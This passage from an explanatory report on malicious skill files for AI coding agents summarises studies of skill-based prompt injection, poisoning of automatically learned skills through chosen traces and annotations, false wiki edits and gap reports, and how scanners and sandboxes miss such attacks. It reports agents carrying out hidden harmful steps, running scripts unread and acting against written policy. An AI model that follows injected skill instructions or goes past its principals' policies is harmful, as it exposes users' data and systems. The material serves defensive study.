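The same skill failed in Claude's web version, which allowed outgoing traffic only to package managers and so blocked the upload. The researchers then changed the skill so that Claude's reply included a link containing a password from the last slide. The restriction did not apply to the user, so opening the link would have sent the password to the linked site.

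This demonstration showed what could happen but gave no estimate of how often. It also relied on a user who didn't read the skill's files and gave broad approval, although both habits are common enough. O'Reilly compared agents' permission requests to cookie banners and security warnings, which people learn to click through.

### Skill-Inject

*Skill-Inject*, published in February 2026, measured how often agents follow harmful instructions hidden in skills. Schmotz and colleagues placed such instructions in 23 skills for work such as document processing, payments and healthcare, and paired each instruction with a realistic user task, which gave 202 combinations. They ran OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in each company's own coding agent, and checked whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

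Some instructions were obviously harmful in any organisation, such as deleting the file system or encrypting the user's documents and sending the password away. Others, like the backup line, were contextual and could be legitimate in some organisations.

The paper's headline rate of up to 80% comes from the contextual group. Agents with no policy to consult followed these instructions in 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of cases. Many of those cases are hard to call failures. For example, a new employee would probably also make a backup if the instructions asked for one and nobody had forbidden it.

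The results for obviously harmful instructions are easier to interpret. The second column below gives the success rate for a single run. The third gives the share of instructions that succeeded at least once when the researchers tried each one at five different places in the file.

| Model | One run | At least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
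| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The two columns use different sets of instructions and different automated judges, so small differences between them mean little. Still, an agent's mistakes do not appear to be independent. If each attempt on GPT-5.2-Codex had an independent 42.7% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 94% of the time (1 − 0.573⁵), but the measured figure was 61.1%. Some instructions seem to work on a model almost wherever they appear, while others keep failing. An attacker who found an instruction that works could expect it to succeed repeatedly, which matters when hundreds of engineers load the same skill.

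In the contextual tests, Schmotz and colleagues also gave agents a written company policy that either authorised or prohibited the action. Averaged over three models, agents carried out the action in 43.1% of cases when the policy authorised it and 26.1% when the policy prohibited it. An agent that followed the policy perfectly would always carry out authorised actions and never carry out prohibited ones. Prohibiting the action made agents less likely to carry it out, but did not reliably prevent it.

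Adding a sentence to the skill's description as well raised the attack's success rate under a prohibition from 26.1% to 43.7%, close to the 46.8% measured with no policy and no altered description. (The paper's text gives slightly smaller gains than its table.) The researchers suggest that the model reads the description first and then treats the harmful step as a normal part of the skill. Reviewers should therefore check a change to the description as carefully as a change to the steps, even though it looks like a change to a label.

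### Harm in the text and harm in the scripts

A poisoned skill can cause harm through its instructions or its code. A model has to read harmful instructions before following them, so it has a chance to refuse, but it can run a harmful script without reading it.

In *Skill-Inject*, attacks succeeded more often when the harmful part was in a script than when it was in the text. The rates were 71.8% and 53.8% for contextual attacks, and 62.8% and 53.7% for obviously harmful ones. The model often hadn't checked the script before running it. The paper's text reports an average gap of more than 30 percentage points, but its table gives gaps of 18 and 9, and the table is the safer source.

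*MalSkillBench* found a similar difference when building its collection of test attacks. Its software generated malicious skills, had a real coding agent load each one in an isolated environment, and kept only those that carried out their intended harm. About 94.5% of the code attacks passed this check, compared with 75.8% of the instruction attacks. A script does much the same thing every time, while the effect of an instruction depends on how the model interprets it. The pass rates also depend on how well the software wrote each kind of attack, so they don't measure obedience alone.

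The benchmark also includes a mixed form, in which the text has the agent prepare a file and a script then uses that file to complete the harmful action. Neither the text nor the script needs to look malicious on its own. An institution could close the code channel and block this mixed form by banning scripts from its skills, but its agents could still run commands described in the text.

### A test on two company coding agents

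Transurban, a toll-road company, wanted to know how risky skill files were for the coding agents it offered its engineers. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested two of those agents in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, published in August. The agents were Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen Code, running Qwen3-Coder-Plus. (A different group rechecked malicious skills and studied ClawHub's scanners.)

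The researchers took 471 real attack commands from a library that security teams use for exercises. Six language models each wrote an innocent description for every command, which produced 2,826 skills. Every skill presented its command as a required preparation step. The user always asked for a simple web application, and the agents could run commands without approval.

Gemini CLI complied in 95.5% to 96.1% of completed runs and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%. The lower figure in each range comes from majority votes by three small language models used as judges, and the higher one corrects for statements of intent that the judges missed.

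For these rates, Yang and colleagues counted a run as a success if the agent declared that it would run the command, whether or not it did. They confirmed that a command had run in only one of the 5,629 completed runs. They attribute this low number to the test environment and its 120-second limit, which often stopped the agent before it could run the command. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves open how many agents would have noticed a problem just before running the command. The result for Qwen Code is less certain than the others because it often mentioned the step without clearly committing to it. The three judges individually put its rate at 22%, 72% and 95%. One author labelled a sample by hand without seeing the judges' votes, which led to an estimate of 70.9%.

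Yang and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound on the risk because they used only one simple way of disguising the commands. That seems doubtful, since the request encouraged the agent to comply by telling it to read the whole directory, learn about the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without interaction. A developer who asked for a small change in an existing project might see a lower rate.

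The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in just 1.99% of all runs. More often, when they avoided the attack, they never mentioned the step, or mentioned it and moved on. In about 10% of the runs where Qwen Code didn't comply, it declined because the command had nothing to do with building a web application. Its compliance rate fell to 38.5% for commands that sent data out of the system, while Gemini CLI's stayed at 95.5%. Agents may do better to check whether a step belongs to the task than to look for signs of malice. That check would not help much if an attacker changed a deployment skill's own steps, because those do belong to the task.

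### Results on newer models

Several of the models in *Skill-Inject* date from 2025, and companies have released newer ones since. *SkillSecurer* (September 2026) reports in its review of related work that attacks succeeded 34% to 57% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Skill-Inject* measured 46.3% on Sonnet 4.5 for obviously harmful instructions. The attacks differ, so these figures don't show whether the newer model resists them better or worse, but they give no sign that the problem has gone away.

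The older results also don't show that stronger models are reliably safer. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of Anthropic's three models in the test, resisted obvious harm best, and Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than Haiku or Opus. Differences in training probably matter more than size. An institution that changes the model behind its agents should therefore test again, even when the new model is an upgrade.

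Attackers can make do with old models. *SkillJect* (2026), which automates skill poisoning, used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write its attacks on 100 ClawHub skills. Yang and colleagues found that descriptions written by Llama 3 8B, which runs on an ordinary computer, worked about as well as those from commercial models.

### What laboratory success rates leave out

A success rate in these tests usually measures how often an agent complies with a skill it has already loaded. An outside publisher must first get the skill found and chosen. The rates for these steps can't be combined into a reliable overall figure, because they come from different models, skills and attacks. Multiplying the rates for reaching the top ten (80%), winning the agent's choice (77.6%) and getting GPT-5.2-Codex to obey an obviously harmful instruction (42.7%) gives about 27%, but this also ignores whether anyone searches for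 the skill or installs it. For an insider who edits a skill in daily use, the 42.7% alone would be a closer estimate.

The tests also simplify what happens after the agent decides to comply. Yang and colleagues approved every command automatically, whereas a company might require a person's approval or block unknown servers. These controls can make an attack that succeeded in the laboratory harmless in practice. Real attackers, however, can adjust an instruction to a particular agent, and Schmotz and colleagues expect this would raise the success rate well above the one measured.

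Researchers also test a wider mix of attacks than criminals use, because they try to cover many kinds of harm while criminals repeat what works. Among the real malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, 86.3% used a fake required program, as ClawHavoc did, and almost none used prompt injection. An average over many laboratory attacks therefore doesn't predict how well a typical public attack would work.

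For a private registry, the larger gap is that these tests added harmful text to a skill, which the agent could in principle recognise. The five-word deletion in the invented payments example leaves no harmful text to recognise. An agent that follows the altered skill is treating a company procedure as it should, so a model that refuses every obvious attack in *Skill-Inject* could still release the payment software with one approval.

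## Can a procedure be poisoned without editing it?

An attacker can poison a procedure without editing it, by supplying misleading material to whoever writes it. Some systems write skills automatically from records of agents' past work, and laboratory tests show that carefully chosen records can produce a harmful skill. Yahoo's skills come from internal documents and staff reports, which could similarly mislead an author, although Bakal reports no such attack.

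### How a record of work becomes a skill

Zep Agent Skills, a service that Chalef and colleagues describe, learns procedures from agents' experience. An agent's software records each attempt at a task as a trace, an ordered list of the model's turns, its tool calls and their results. A person, a tool or the agent itself reports whether the attempt succeeded. One language model then drafts a procedure from the successful traces, another checks each claim in the draft against the recorded events, and the service stores the result as a skill. Later agents search for the skill and follow it, and the outcomes of their work change its search ranking.

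False or misleading evidence can enter at every step:

| Step | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Collect a run | Hostile text in a user's message or a tool's output becomes part of the trace |
| Judge it successful | An agent claims success for a failed run, or someone without authority vouches for it |
| Extract a procedure | The model copies a planted instruction, or drops the condition that made a step correct |
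| Store it | Automatic approval, the default in Zep's service, admits the skill before a person has read it |
| Reuse it | Apparent successes move a harmful skill up the search results |

Chalef and colleagues trace the idea of attacking an agent through its own records to two attacks on agent memory, the store of facts and past interactions that an agent consults. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker plants records that the agent retrieves when a later query contains a chosen trigger. In MINJA (2025), the attacker has no access to the memory and only sends queries, which lead the agent to write the malicious records itself. They argue that a poisoned skill is more dangerous than a poisoned memory because the agent follows the skill as instructions.

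### SkillPoison: a harmful rule from honest successes

Early attempts to apply this idea to learned skills often failed. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tried two existing attacks, SkillJack and PoisonedEvolution, on two research systems that learn skills, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill. The systems rejected 24 of the 36 attempts as unsafe, learned part of the intended behaviour in nine and all of it in three. A harmful step tends to conflict with the task, so the software that analyses the trace may detect it. If the step makes the task fail, the systems are less likely to learn from the trace, because they learn mainly from successes.

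SkillPoison avoids both problems by using only genuine successes. The attacker chooses which successful runs the system learns from and attaches explanatory notes to them. The attacker can't change what the agent did, how its work was judged, the learning software or the finished skill.

As Zhang and colleagues define it, the attack succeeds when the finished skill contains the behaviour the attacker wants, p\*, and applies this otherwise sound step in at least one situation where it is wrong. If Γ\* is the set of situations where p\* is correct and Γ̂ is the set where the skill applies it, the second condition means that Γ̂ \ Γ\* is not empty.

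The attacker picks runs in which a step was correct and clearly affected the result. The notes attribute the success to that step and describe what might have happened without it. Because the runs come from several categories of task, the step appears to be what they have in common. When the system generalises from them as it normally would, it keeps the step but drops the condition for using it.

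One example uses pandas, a Python library for working with tables. In the chosen runs, the correct answer required the agent to renumber a table's rows. The learned skill told agents, as a general rule, to renumber rows after filtering, grouping or selecting them. A later task needed the original row numbers, and an agent that could solve it without the skill got it wrong with it.

The invented payments skill could lose its emergency condition this way. Suppose an agent learns from 15 releases, each of which went out with one approval during a major incident. If the company declared the incident in another system, the traces may barely mention it. The learned skill could then offer the emergency entry whenever an approver is slow, the same result as the five-word deletion, even though nobody edited a file and every trace was true.

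### How well SkillPoison worked

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack with 15 successful runs, three models and three kinds of task. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and writing pandas code. They counted an attack as successful when the agent both failed a question it had answered correctly without the attack and showed the target behaviour in its output.

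| Model | Learning system | Inference | Paraphrase | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | AutoSkill | 73.7% | 17.9% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Trace2Skill | 71.1% | 95.7% | 36.6% |
| Qwen V3.8 Flash | AutoSkill | 84.0% | 64.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen V3.8 Flash | Trace2Skill | 78.0% | 24.1% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | AutoSkill | 34.0% | 52.3% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Trace2Skill | 26.6% | 17.2% | 23.8% |

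The paper's headline rate of 95.71% is the highest of these 18 results, and the median is about 38%. At least one rate, the 84.0% reported for one test, also seems to be wrong. In that test, the agent answered 85% of the questions correctly without the attack and 37% with it. This means at most 63% of all the questions can have gone from right to wrong, which is 74% of those it first answered correctly. The rates are therefore better evidence that the attack works than of how often it works.

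The attack succeeded more often when skills were built from more runs. For DeepSeek and Trace2Skill on the paraphrase task, the success rate rose from 23.5% with five runs to 73.5% with ten and 95.7% with 15. But the attacker had chosen all the runs used to build each skill. A working system would also learn from ordinary runs, some of which might show the missing condition, and this experiment doesn't measure how much they would weaken the attack. The test questions also favoured the attacker, because they came from categories where the target behaviour could matter.

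An institution would probably notice the most successful attack, which cut the agent's accuracy on paraphrases from 79% to 4%. The same model and learning system fell from 54% to 36% on code, a drop that staff could more easily mistake for the model being unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see which mattered, though they didn't test a separate defence. With AutoSkill and DeepSeek, accuracy on the inference task rose from 24% under the full attack to 96% without the notes. Removing only the note about what might have happened without the step cut the attack's success rate from 73.7% to 1.0%. A learning system that refused notes from outsiders could therefore block much of the attack on this task. Refusing notes might help less with code, where removing them all raised accuracy only from 44.1% to 45.2%, compared with 53.6% without an attack.

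These experiments used academic benchmarks rather than company procedures. The method may still matter more to private registries than to public ones, because an institution that learns skills from its own work has to trust its own records.

### Five threats to a service that learns skills

Chalef and colleagues list five threats to their service and the checks that address each one. They use "namespace" to mean the store of traces and skills belonging to one deployed agent.

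| Threat | Checks |
|---|---|
| A skill copies a name, credential or private address from a trace | The drafting model replaces such details with placeholders, and scanners reject drafts that still contain them |
| A skill keeps instructions that an attacker planted in a trace | The models treat the trace as data, and scanners reject instructions that came from a tool's output |
| A failed or harmful run passes for a success | The service rates the evidence by who verified it, and only independently verified successes can support a new skill |
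| Evidence from one organisation reaches another through a skill | Each skill draws on one namespace, and a person must approve any sharing with another |
| A skill directs agents to change data, send messages or move money | The service doesn't run skills itself, and an institution can require a person to approve skills that use certain tools |

The check on successes is stricter than asking the agent whether it succeeded. A tool must be on the namespace's list of registered verifiers before its verdict counts as independent, and a person needs permission to verify outcomes. If two verdicts conflict, the service won't automatically admit a skill based on that trace. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that the check establishes a verdict's source but not its truth.

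Their evaluation measured whether learned skills help agents, not whether the checks stop attackers. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out tasks in three benchmarks, the service turned its successful attempts into skills, and three weaker models then tried the same tasks with them. The skills raised the pass rate in all 26 combinations of model, effort setting and benchmark, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. The closest result to a security test came from scanning one benchmark's skills for leaked test answers, which found none. This helps rule out cheating on the benchmark, but it is little evidence of whether the service would catch a planted instruction or a customer's name.

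SkillPoison would probably pass the check for false successes because its successes are real, but other parts of the design might stop it. The model that reviews a draft checks whether the cited events support each claim, and records of emergency releases don't support a rule for every release. The service also learns from one family of tasks at a time, so an attacker would have less variety to exploit.

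However, the reviewing model can fail to notice that a condition has been lost. In one group of benchmark tasks, some versions asked about items that were "liked and downloaded" and others about items that were "liked or downloaded". Without any attacker involved, the service kept only one of the two rules, and under two of the model settings agents did worse on that group with the skills than without them.

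Once the service has admitted a skill, its search ranking depends partly on a weight:

w = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

Here n is the number of separate successful attempts behind the skill, counting an attempt and its retries as one. Of the skill's later uses, t had an independently verified outcome, and s of those succeeded. The constant k sets how much weight the original evidence gets relative to later experience.

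A new skill with one supporting attempt starts with a weight of 0.5, while one with 15 starts at about 0.94. An attacker who supplies many good examples gets a higher starting weight as well as a more convincing rule. If k were 10, five verified failures in a row would lower the weight from 0.94 to about 0.63, which is still higher than the 0.5 of an honest new skill with one supporting attempt.

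The poisoned payments skill might never record a failure. Each release would work, so a verifier that checked only whether the new version was running would count every use as a success. The skill would rise in the rankings until someone changed the verifier to check the number of approvals as well.

### False documents and gap reports at Yahoo

Yahoo's skills don't come automatically from traces, but agents help to maintain them. Bakal describes four skills for this purpose:

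- The authoring skill drafts a new skill from a source document, such as a runbook or a security standard. With a good source, drafting takes minutes.
- The evaluation skill, which scores every proposed change, also gives feedback on a new draft, and the author works through it until the draft passes.
- The gap-reporting skill lets an engineer report that a skill is missing, incomplete or wrong, and say what they expected to happen. Each report feeds into the next round of writing.
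- The discovery skill searches the company's internal documents when no existing skill fits a request. The engineer can then use a gap report to propose what it finds as a new skill.

These four skills could give people without merge rights some influence, because more staff can usually edit an internal wiki or report a fault than approve a change to the registry.

Suppose the invented payments company used the same arrangement, and an attacker edited its wiki page on releases to say that one approval is enough whenever the second approver takes more than 15 minutes to answer. An engineer asks the authoring skill to update the payments skill. The draft follows the page accurately and cites it, so the evaluation skill passes it. A reviewer sees a tidy change with an official source and approves it.

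An attacker could achieve the same result without a false document by filing a misleading gap report. The attacker reports that releases stall when approvers are in meetings, and gives the emergency entry as the expected solution. The complaint is true, which makes the solution look reasonable, and a busy maintainer might accept both.

The discovery skill could even lead an honest employee to propose the attacker's rule. An agent could find the altered wiki page while looking for help, and an engineer could follow the page's advice successfully. The engineer, believing the advice to be sound, could then recommend it to the maintainers as a new skill.

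Human review before a change is merged is the best place to stop all of these. The evaluation skill can check that a draft has a source and matches it, but it may not be able to detect that the source is false. A signature on the finished skill wouldn't help either, because the authorized signers would be signing a skill that already contains the wrong rule.

The reviewer would need to check who last changed the wiki page and ask the risk team, which owns the control, whether it agreed to the new rule. With a gap report, the maintainer can confirm that releases do stall and still leave the solution to the risk team. Consulting the owner about every change would be slow in a collection like Yahoo's, which merged 68 sets of changes in its first 57 days. A company could require consultation only for changes that remove a check, widen an exception or give agents a new way to reach a credential.

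## How well do scanners find malicious skills?

The best scanners catch over 90% of the malicious skills in most researchers' test collections. They also flag some harmless skills, and since harmless skills far outnumber malicious ones in a public registry, most of the alarms there are probably false. In a private registry, the harder problem is detecting a change that looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the institution's rules.

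### How scanners reach a verdict

A rule-based scanner compares a skill's files with a list of patterns, such as code that reads a password file or text that tells the agent to ignore earlier instructions. Each match has a severity, and the scanner blocks the skill if the matches are serious enough. Some rules look for combinations, such as one in skillscan-security, a free scanner by an independent developer, that flags skills that both read a secret and contact the network. Rule-based scanners take little compute and give the same result every time, but they find only what someone has written a rule for.

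A language-model scanner uses a model to judge the skill in context. Cisco's skill-scanner applies its rules, then prompts a model once with the skill's contents to look for further findings. The model can add findings or raise their severity but can't remove any. In NVIDIA's SkillSpector, three specialised model checks inspect each file, and a further pass discards any finding it can't confirm, including those from SkillSpector's rules. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses an agent to explore the files, audit them and review its own findings, then deducts points from 100 for each remaining problem. Skill-vetter is itself a skill, a checklist that a coding agent follows to carry out a review and make a recommendation.

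A sandbox scanner runs the skill in an isolated environment and records which files it opens, which programs it starts and where it sends data. This takes longer, but the verdict is based on what happened when an agent used the skill.

Yang and colleagues, who rechecked the 157 skills from the 98,380-skill survey, also listed the scanners that five registries use:

| Registry | Scanners |
|---|---|
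| ClawHub | Its own rule engine, SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard |
| skillmd.com | SkillMD Review, skill-scanner, SkillSpector |
| skills.sh | Gen Agent Trust Hub, Snyk Agent Scan, Socket |
| SkillsMP | None |
| skills.rest | None |

ClawHub also uses VirusTotal. The three scanning services for skills.sh run on their makers' servers, so outsiders can't inspect how they classify skills. None of the open-source scanners in the table runs the skill.

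### Six scanners on the same skills

Yang and colleagues tested four open-source scanners that registries use, along with skillscan-security and skill-vetter, which had done well in independent benchmarks. They assembled 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. Two datasets came from real registries, and researchers had constructed the attacks in the other five.

The relabelling described earlier turned some skills that the original researchers had called malicious into benign examples. These are unusually hard for a scanner, since they had already misled people. Yang and colleagues also left out skills that were merely risky or whose intent was unclear, because the scanners have no separate category for them. This made the test easier in one respect than real work, since a registry has to decide what to do with such skills.

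The table gives each scanner's results with rules alone, and with at least one of the three language models in the study.

| Scanner | Language model | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's rule engine | None | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | None | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | None | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector | None | 48.0% | 17.3% |
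| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% |

Among all six scanners, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had the best overall score, missing 7.0% of malicious skills and flagging 6.3% of benign ones, but no registry in the study uses it to screen listings. Among the scanners that registries do use, skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 scored best, missing 4.9% of malicious skills and flagging 17.8% of benign ones.

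ClawHub's rule engine made no false alarms but caught only 7.4% of malicious skills. Its silence about a skill therefore means very little.

Changing a scanner's language model can affect its results as much as switching to a different scanner. When Yang and colleagues replaced Qwen3.6 with GPT-5.4 in skill-vetter, false alarms rose nearly fivefold, while misses fell by less than two percentage points. The estimated cost per skill rose from about a tenth of a cent to 50 cents. AI-Infra-Guard caught 72.6% of the 95 relabelled malicious skills with Qwen3.6 but 9.5% with DeepSeek-V4.

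The same scanner using the same model can also give different verdicts when it scans a skill again. In three runs with Qwen3.6 on the 129 relabelled skills, AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed at least once for 64.3% of them, and skill-vetter's for 33.3%. Most overall scores stayed stable because new errors replaced those that disappeared. A clean result on a repeat scan therefore doesn't show that the first alarm was a mistake.

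### Why most alarms in a public registry may be false

A scanner that flags only 6.3% of benign skills sounds accurate, but the value of its alarms depends on how many malicious skills there are to find. If p is the share of skills that are malicious, r the share of malicious skills the scanner catches, and f the share of benign skills it flags, then the share of alarms that are right is:

pr / (pr + f(1 − p))

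The 98,380-skill survey labelled 157 skills as malicious, so p is about 0.16%. At that rate, a registry of 100,000 skills would contain about 160 malicious skills and 99,840 benign ones. If skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 performed as it did in testing, it would flag 93.0% of the malicious skills, or about 148, and 6.3% of the benign ones, or about 6,290. About 2.3% of the flagged skills would be malicious, so reviewers would have to examine about 43 flagged skills for every malicious one they found. The scanner would miss about 11 malicious skills.

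The result depends heavily on the share of malicious skills. The table shows the same calculation with the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed among 66,157 on ClawHub, and with the 341 that Koi found among 2,857 during ClawHavoc.

| Source of the malicious share | Malicious share | True alarms per 100,000 skills (skill-vetter) | False alarms per 100,000 skills (skill-vetter) | Alarms that are right (skill-vetter) | Alarms that are right (skill-scanner) |
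|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98,380-skill survey | 0.16% | 148 | 6,290 | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.95% | 881 | 6,240 | 12.4% | 4.9% |
| Koi | 11.9% | 11,100 | 5,548 | 66.7% | 42.0% |

Most of skill-vetter's alarms would therefore be right at the height of a large campaign, but most would be false after the registry had deleted the campaign's skills.

The calculation makes two assumptions, neither of them quite true: that the surveys found every malicious skill, and that the scanners make errors in a registry at the same rates as in the test. If we count only the 95 skills still labelled malicious after relabelling, instead of the survey's original 157, the share of alarms that are correct drops from 2.3% to 1.4%. If the survey missed many malicious skills, the true share would be higher.

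The false-alarm rate may also be lower in practice. In a test on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, Zhao and colleagues' scanner caught 95.2% of the malicious ones, and 80.2% of its alarms were correct. Those averages imply that it flagged roughly 23% of the benign skills. But when they ran it on ClawHub, it flagged fewer than 4% of the skills, and they confirmed about a quarter of those as malicious. In the seven-registry *MalSkills* survey, reviewers confirmed about two-thirds of the scanner's alarms. A scanner can therefore produce a manageable list from a large registry. These surveys don't show how many malicious skills the scanners missed, because nobody reviewed all the unflagged skills.

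In the ClawHub scan reports that Yang and colleagues collected, SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of skills. If 0.95% of the skills were malicious and the scanner caught them all, only about one warning in 48 would be right. Users who see warnings on nearly half of all listings will probably learn to ignore them.

An institution with a collection the size of Yahoo's has an easier task. At skill-vetter's test rate, 87 legitimate skills would produce five or six false alarms, which one person could check. The actual number could be much higher, because private skills may differ from those used to build and test the scanner. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026; not the Huang who wrote the OpenClaw threat model) reports this effect for a small trained model. To catch 99% of malicious skills, the model had to flag 20–25% of benign skills from sources it knew from training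 and about 50% of those from unfamiliar sources.

### What causes false alarms and misses

Yang and colleagues classified 2,790 of the findings behind false alarms. Access to credentials or local settings accounted for 36%, and almost half of these involved ordinary use of a service. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the company that issued it. Another 10% came from text that resembled an attack on the agent. One skill told the agent to move to the next phase of its work without asking, and the scanner flagged this as an attempt to bypass permissions.

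Encoded procedures are full of such material, which is another reason scanners would probably flag even the legitimate version of the invented payments skill.

Rule-based scanners mostly missed malicious skills because they didn't recognise the harm, especially when it was in prose. The attacks in OASB, one of the seven datasets, are written in ordinary language. Skill-scanner's rules caught 7.5% of the malicious skills in OASB, and adding Qwen3.6 raised this to 96.8%.

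Language-model scanners detected the harm but failed to block the skill in 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the scanner. In 92 of its 177 misses, skill-vetter found the malicious instructions but dismissed them because the skill contained no executable code to carry them out. That reasoning is wrong because the agent can carry out the instructions itself.

Scanners also dismissed threats that matter more to an institution. One skill contained a script that changed where the computer would get future software packages. The skill-vetter review noted that this could lead to tampered packages, but passed the skill because the change did no direct harm. AI-Infra-Guard found instructions to bias company valuations but classified them as a compliance matter outside its scope, even though an attacker may make exactly this kind of change in an institution's registry.

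Some misses had a simpler cause. In 39 cases, skill-scanner's language model never received the instructions because they exceeded its size limit. An incomplete scan should not count as a clean one, though flagging every incomplete scan would cause more false alarms.

Yang and colleagues then added two sets of guidance to skill-vetter's prompt: instructions not to dismiss an attack for the reasons above, and a description of when sensitive operations are legitimate. On skills not used in the first test, the changes improved the combined score for misses and false alarms in eight of nine settings.

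A scanner's miss rate on one collection of attacks may be a poor guide to its miss rate on another. In the ninth setting, the original skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed an average of about 109 of the 154 malicious skills in SkillSafetyBench, a collection the researchers had not used before. The improved version missed about 114, though the same scanner and model had missed only 7.0% in the main test. With GPT-5.4, the improved version missed about 32.

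### Testing scanners on skills that researchers have run

*MalSkillBench* tested most of its malicious skills by running them with a real coding agent, whereas many test collections rely on somebody's opinion that a skill is malicious. Its software gives the agent a request that suits the skill's advertised purpose, then records the agent's reply and the system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network). A skill enters the collection if these records contain an expected sign of the attack, such as a connection to a particular server, or if a language model judges with at least 70% confidence that the expected behaviour occurred.

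This process verified 3,214 of the 3,944 malicious skills. Reviewers checked another 703 from ClawHub by hand, and the last 27 came from scanners' own test files. For attacks through instructions, a skill also counts as verified if the agent recognises the attack and refuses. The 4,000 benign skills are popular ClawHub downloads that had passed the registry's screening, but a few could still be malicious.

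On the full collection, software company Sentry's scanner caught 98.4% of malicious skills when it used a language model, but flagged 23.4% of benign ones. Cisco's scanner caught 92.7% and flagged 36.6%, about twice its false-alarm rate in the study by Yang and colleagues. The difference between the two studies is probably due to their choice of benign skills and language model. Snyk Agent Scan, one of the three services on skills.sh, flagged only 2.1% of benign skills but missed more than 70% of malicious ones.

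Most scanners were worse at catching attacks in a skill's instructions than attacks in its code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of code attacks but 74.8% of instruction attacks. It caught only 35.8% of skills that slanted or falsified the agent's answers. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of instruction attacks, so the results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that the strongest scanner also "collapses" on them.

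The choice of test skills can reverse the ranking of scanners. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the full collection but 87.9% of the real skills from ClawHub. Most of those delivered malware through a fake required program, which antivirus engines are good at recognising. VirusTotal caught only 9.1% of the 33 real skills that mainly stole credentials. A registry could therefore report excellent results against past campaigns while remaining vulnerable to other attacks.

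Combining two kinds of scanner doesn't reliably separate malicious skills from benign ones. *MalSkillBench* paired tools for finding malicious software packages with tools for finding prompt injection. When an alarm from either tool was enough to flag a skill, the pairs that caught nearly all malicious skills also flagged most benign ones. When both tools had to agree, the pairs with the fewest false alarms caught 5% of malicious skills or less. One tool checks the code and the other checks the instructions, but neither checks whether the two together suit the advertised task.

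### What a sandbox can catch

Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that disguised skills often pass static scanners, which inspect files without running them. A sandbox scanner, which runs the skill in isolation, is harder to fool this way because a skill that steals a password still has to read it and send it somewhere.

*Cloak and Detonate* (2026), by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes a sandbox scanner called SkillDetonate. The scanner gives the skill to a real agent in a container and controls every file the agent can open. When the agent or a script tries to read a sensitive file, such as a login key, the scanner returns a unique marker in place of the secret and follows that marker through files, programs and the language model's text.

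Two policies turn these observations into a verdict. One forbids sensitive data from reaching an outside address that the operator hasn't approved. The other forbids the skill from writing outside permitted folders or running programs from untrusted sources. The operator sets the lists of sensitive files, folders and addresses.

Tracking how data moves through a skill reduces false alarms. When the researchers removed this feature, the scanner still caught almost as many attacks, but it flagged 16% of benign skills instead of 2%. It could no longer distinguish a skill that used a key and the network for its normal work from one that sent the key to a stranger.

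SkillDetonate caught an average of 96.7% of the paper's constructed attacks across the original skills and two disguised versions, and 94.8% when the researchers included a fourth set from an independent attack method. On real malicious skills from ClawHub, it caught 87.3%, again averaged over original and disguised versions. That test used 622 of the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench* because the researchers couldn't reproduce the others' effects in a single Linux sandbox.

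The 2% false-alarm rate comes from a small sample, with three alarms on 150 benign skills. Even if the rate holds, most alarms would be false because malicious skills are rare. If 0.95% of skills were malicious and the scanner caught 87.3% of them, about 29% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 12.4% for skill-vetter. If 0.16% were malicious, 6.5% of its alarms would be correct.

SkillDetonate took an average of 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's rule-based scan. One machine scanning 100,000 skills one at a time would need about 177 days. A private collection of 87 skills would take less than four hours, so an institution could rescan the whole collection after a change.

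The main limit is that a sandbox records only what the agent does during the test. In most of the misses on real skills, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not follow it, so there was nothing to detect. A different model, or the same model in another run, might follow it. Other skills did nothing because an outside server had gone offline or an account was missing. *Cloak and Detonate* also warns that a skill can try to detect the sandbox and hide its malicious behaviour. The researchers suggest repeated runs, more realistic environments and an agent trained to follow every branch of the instructions, but they haven't yet built such an agent.

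### When only local policy makes a step wrong

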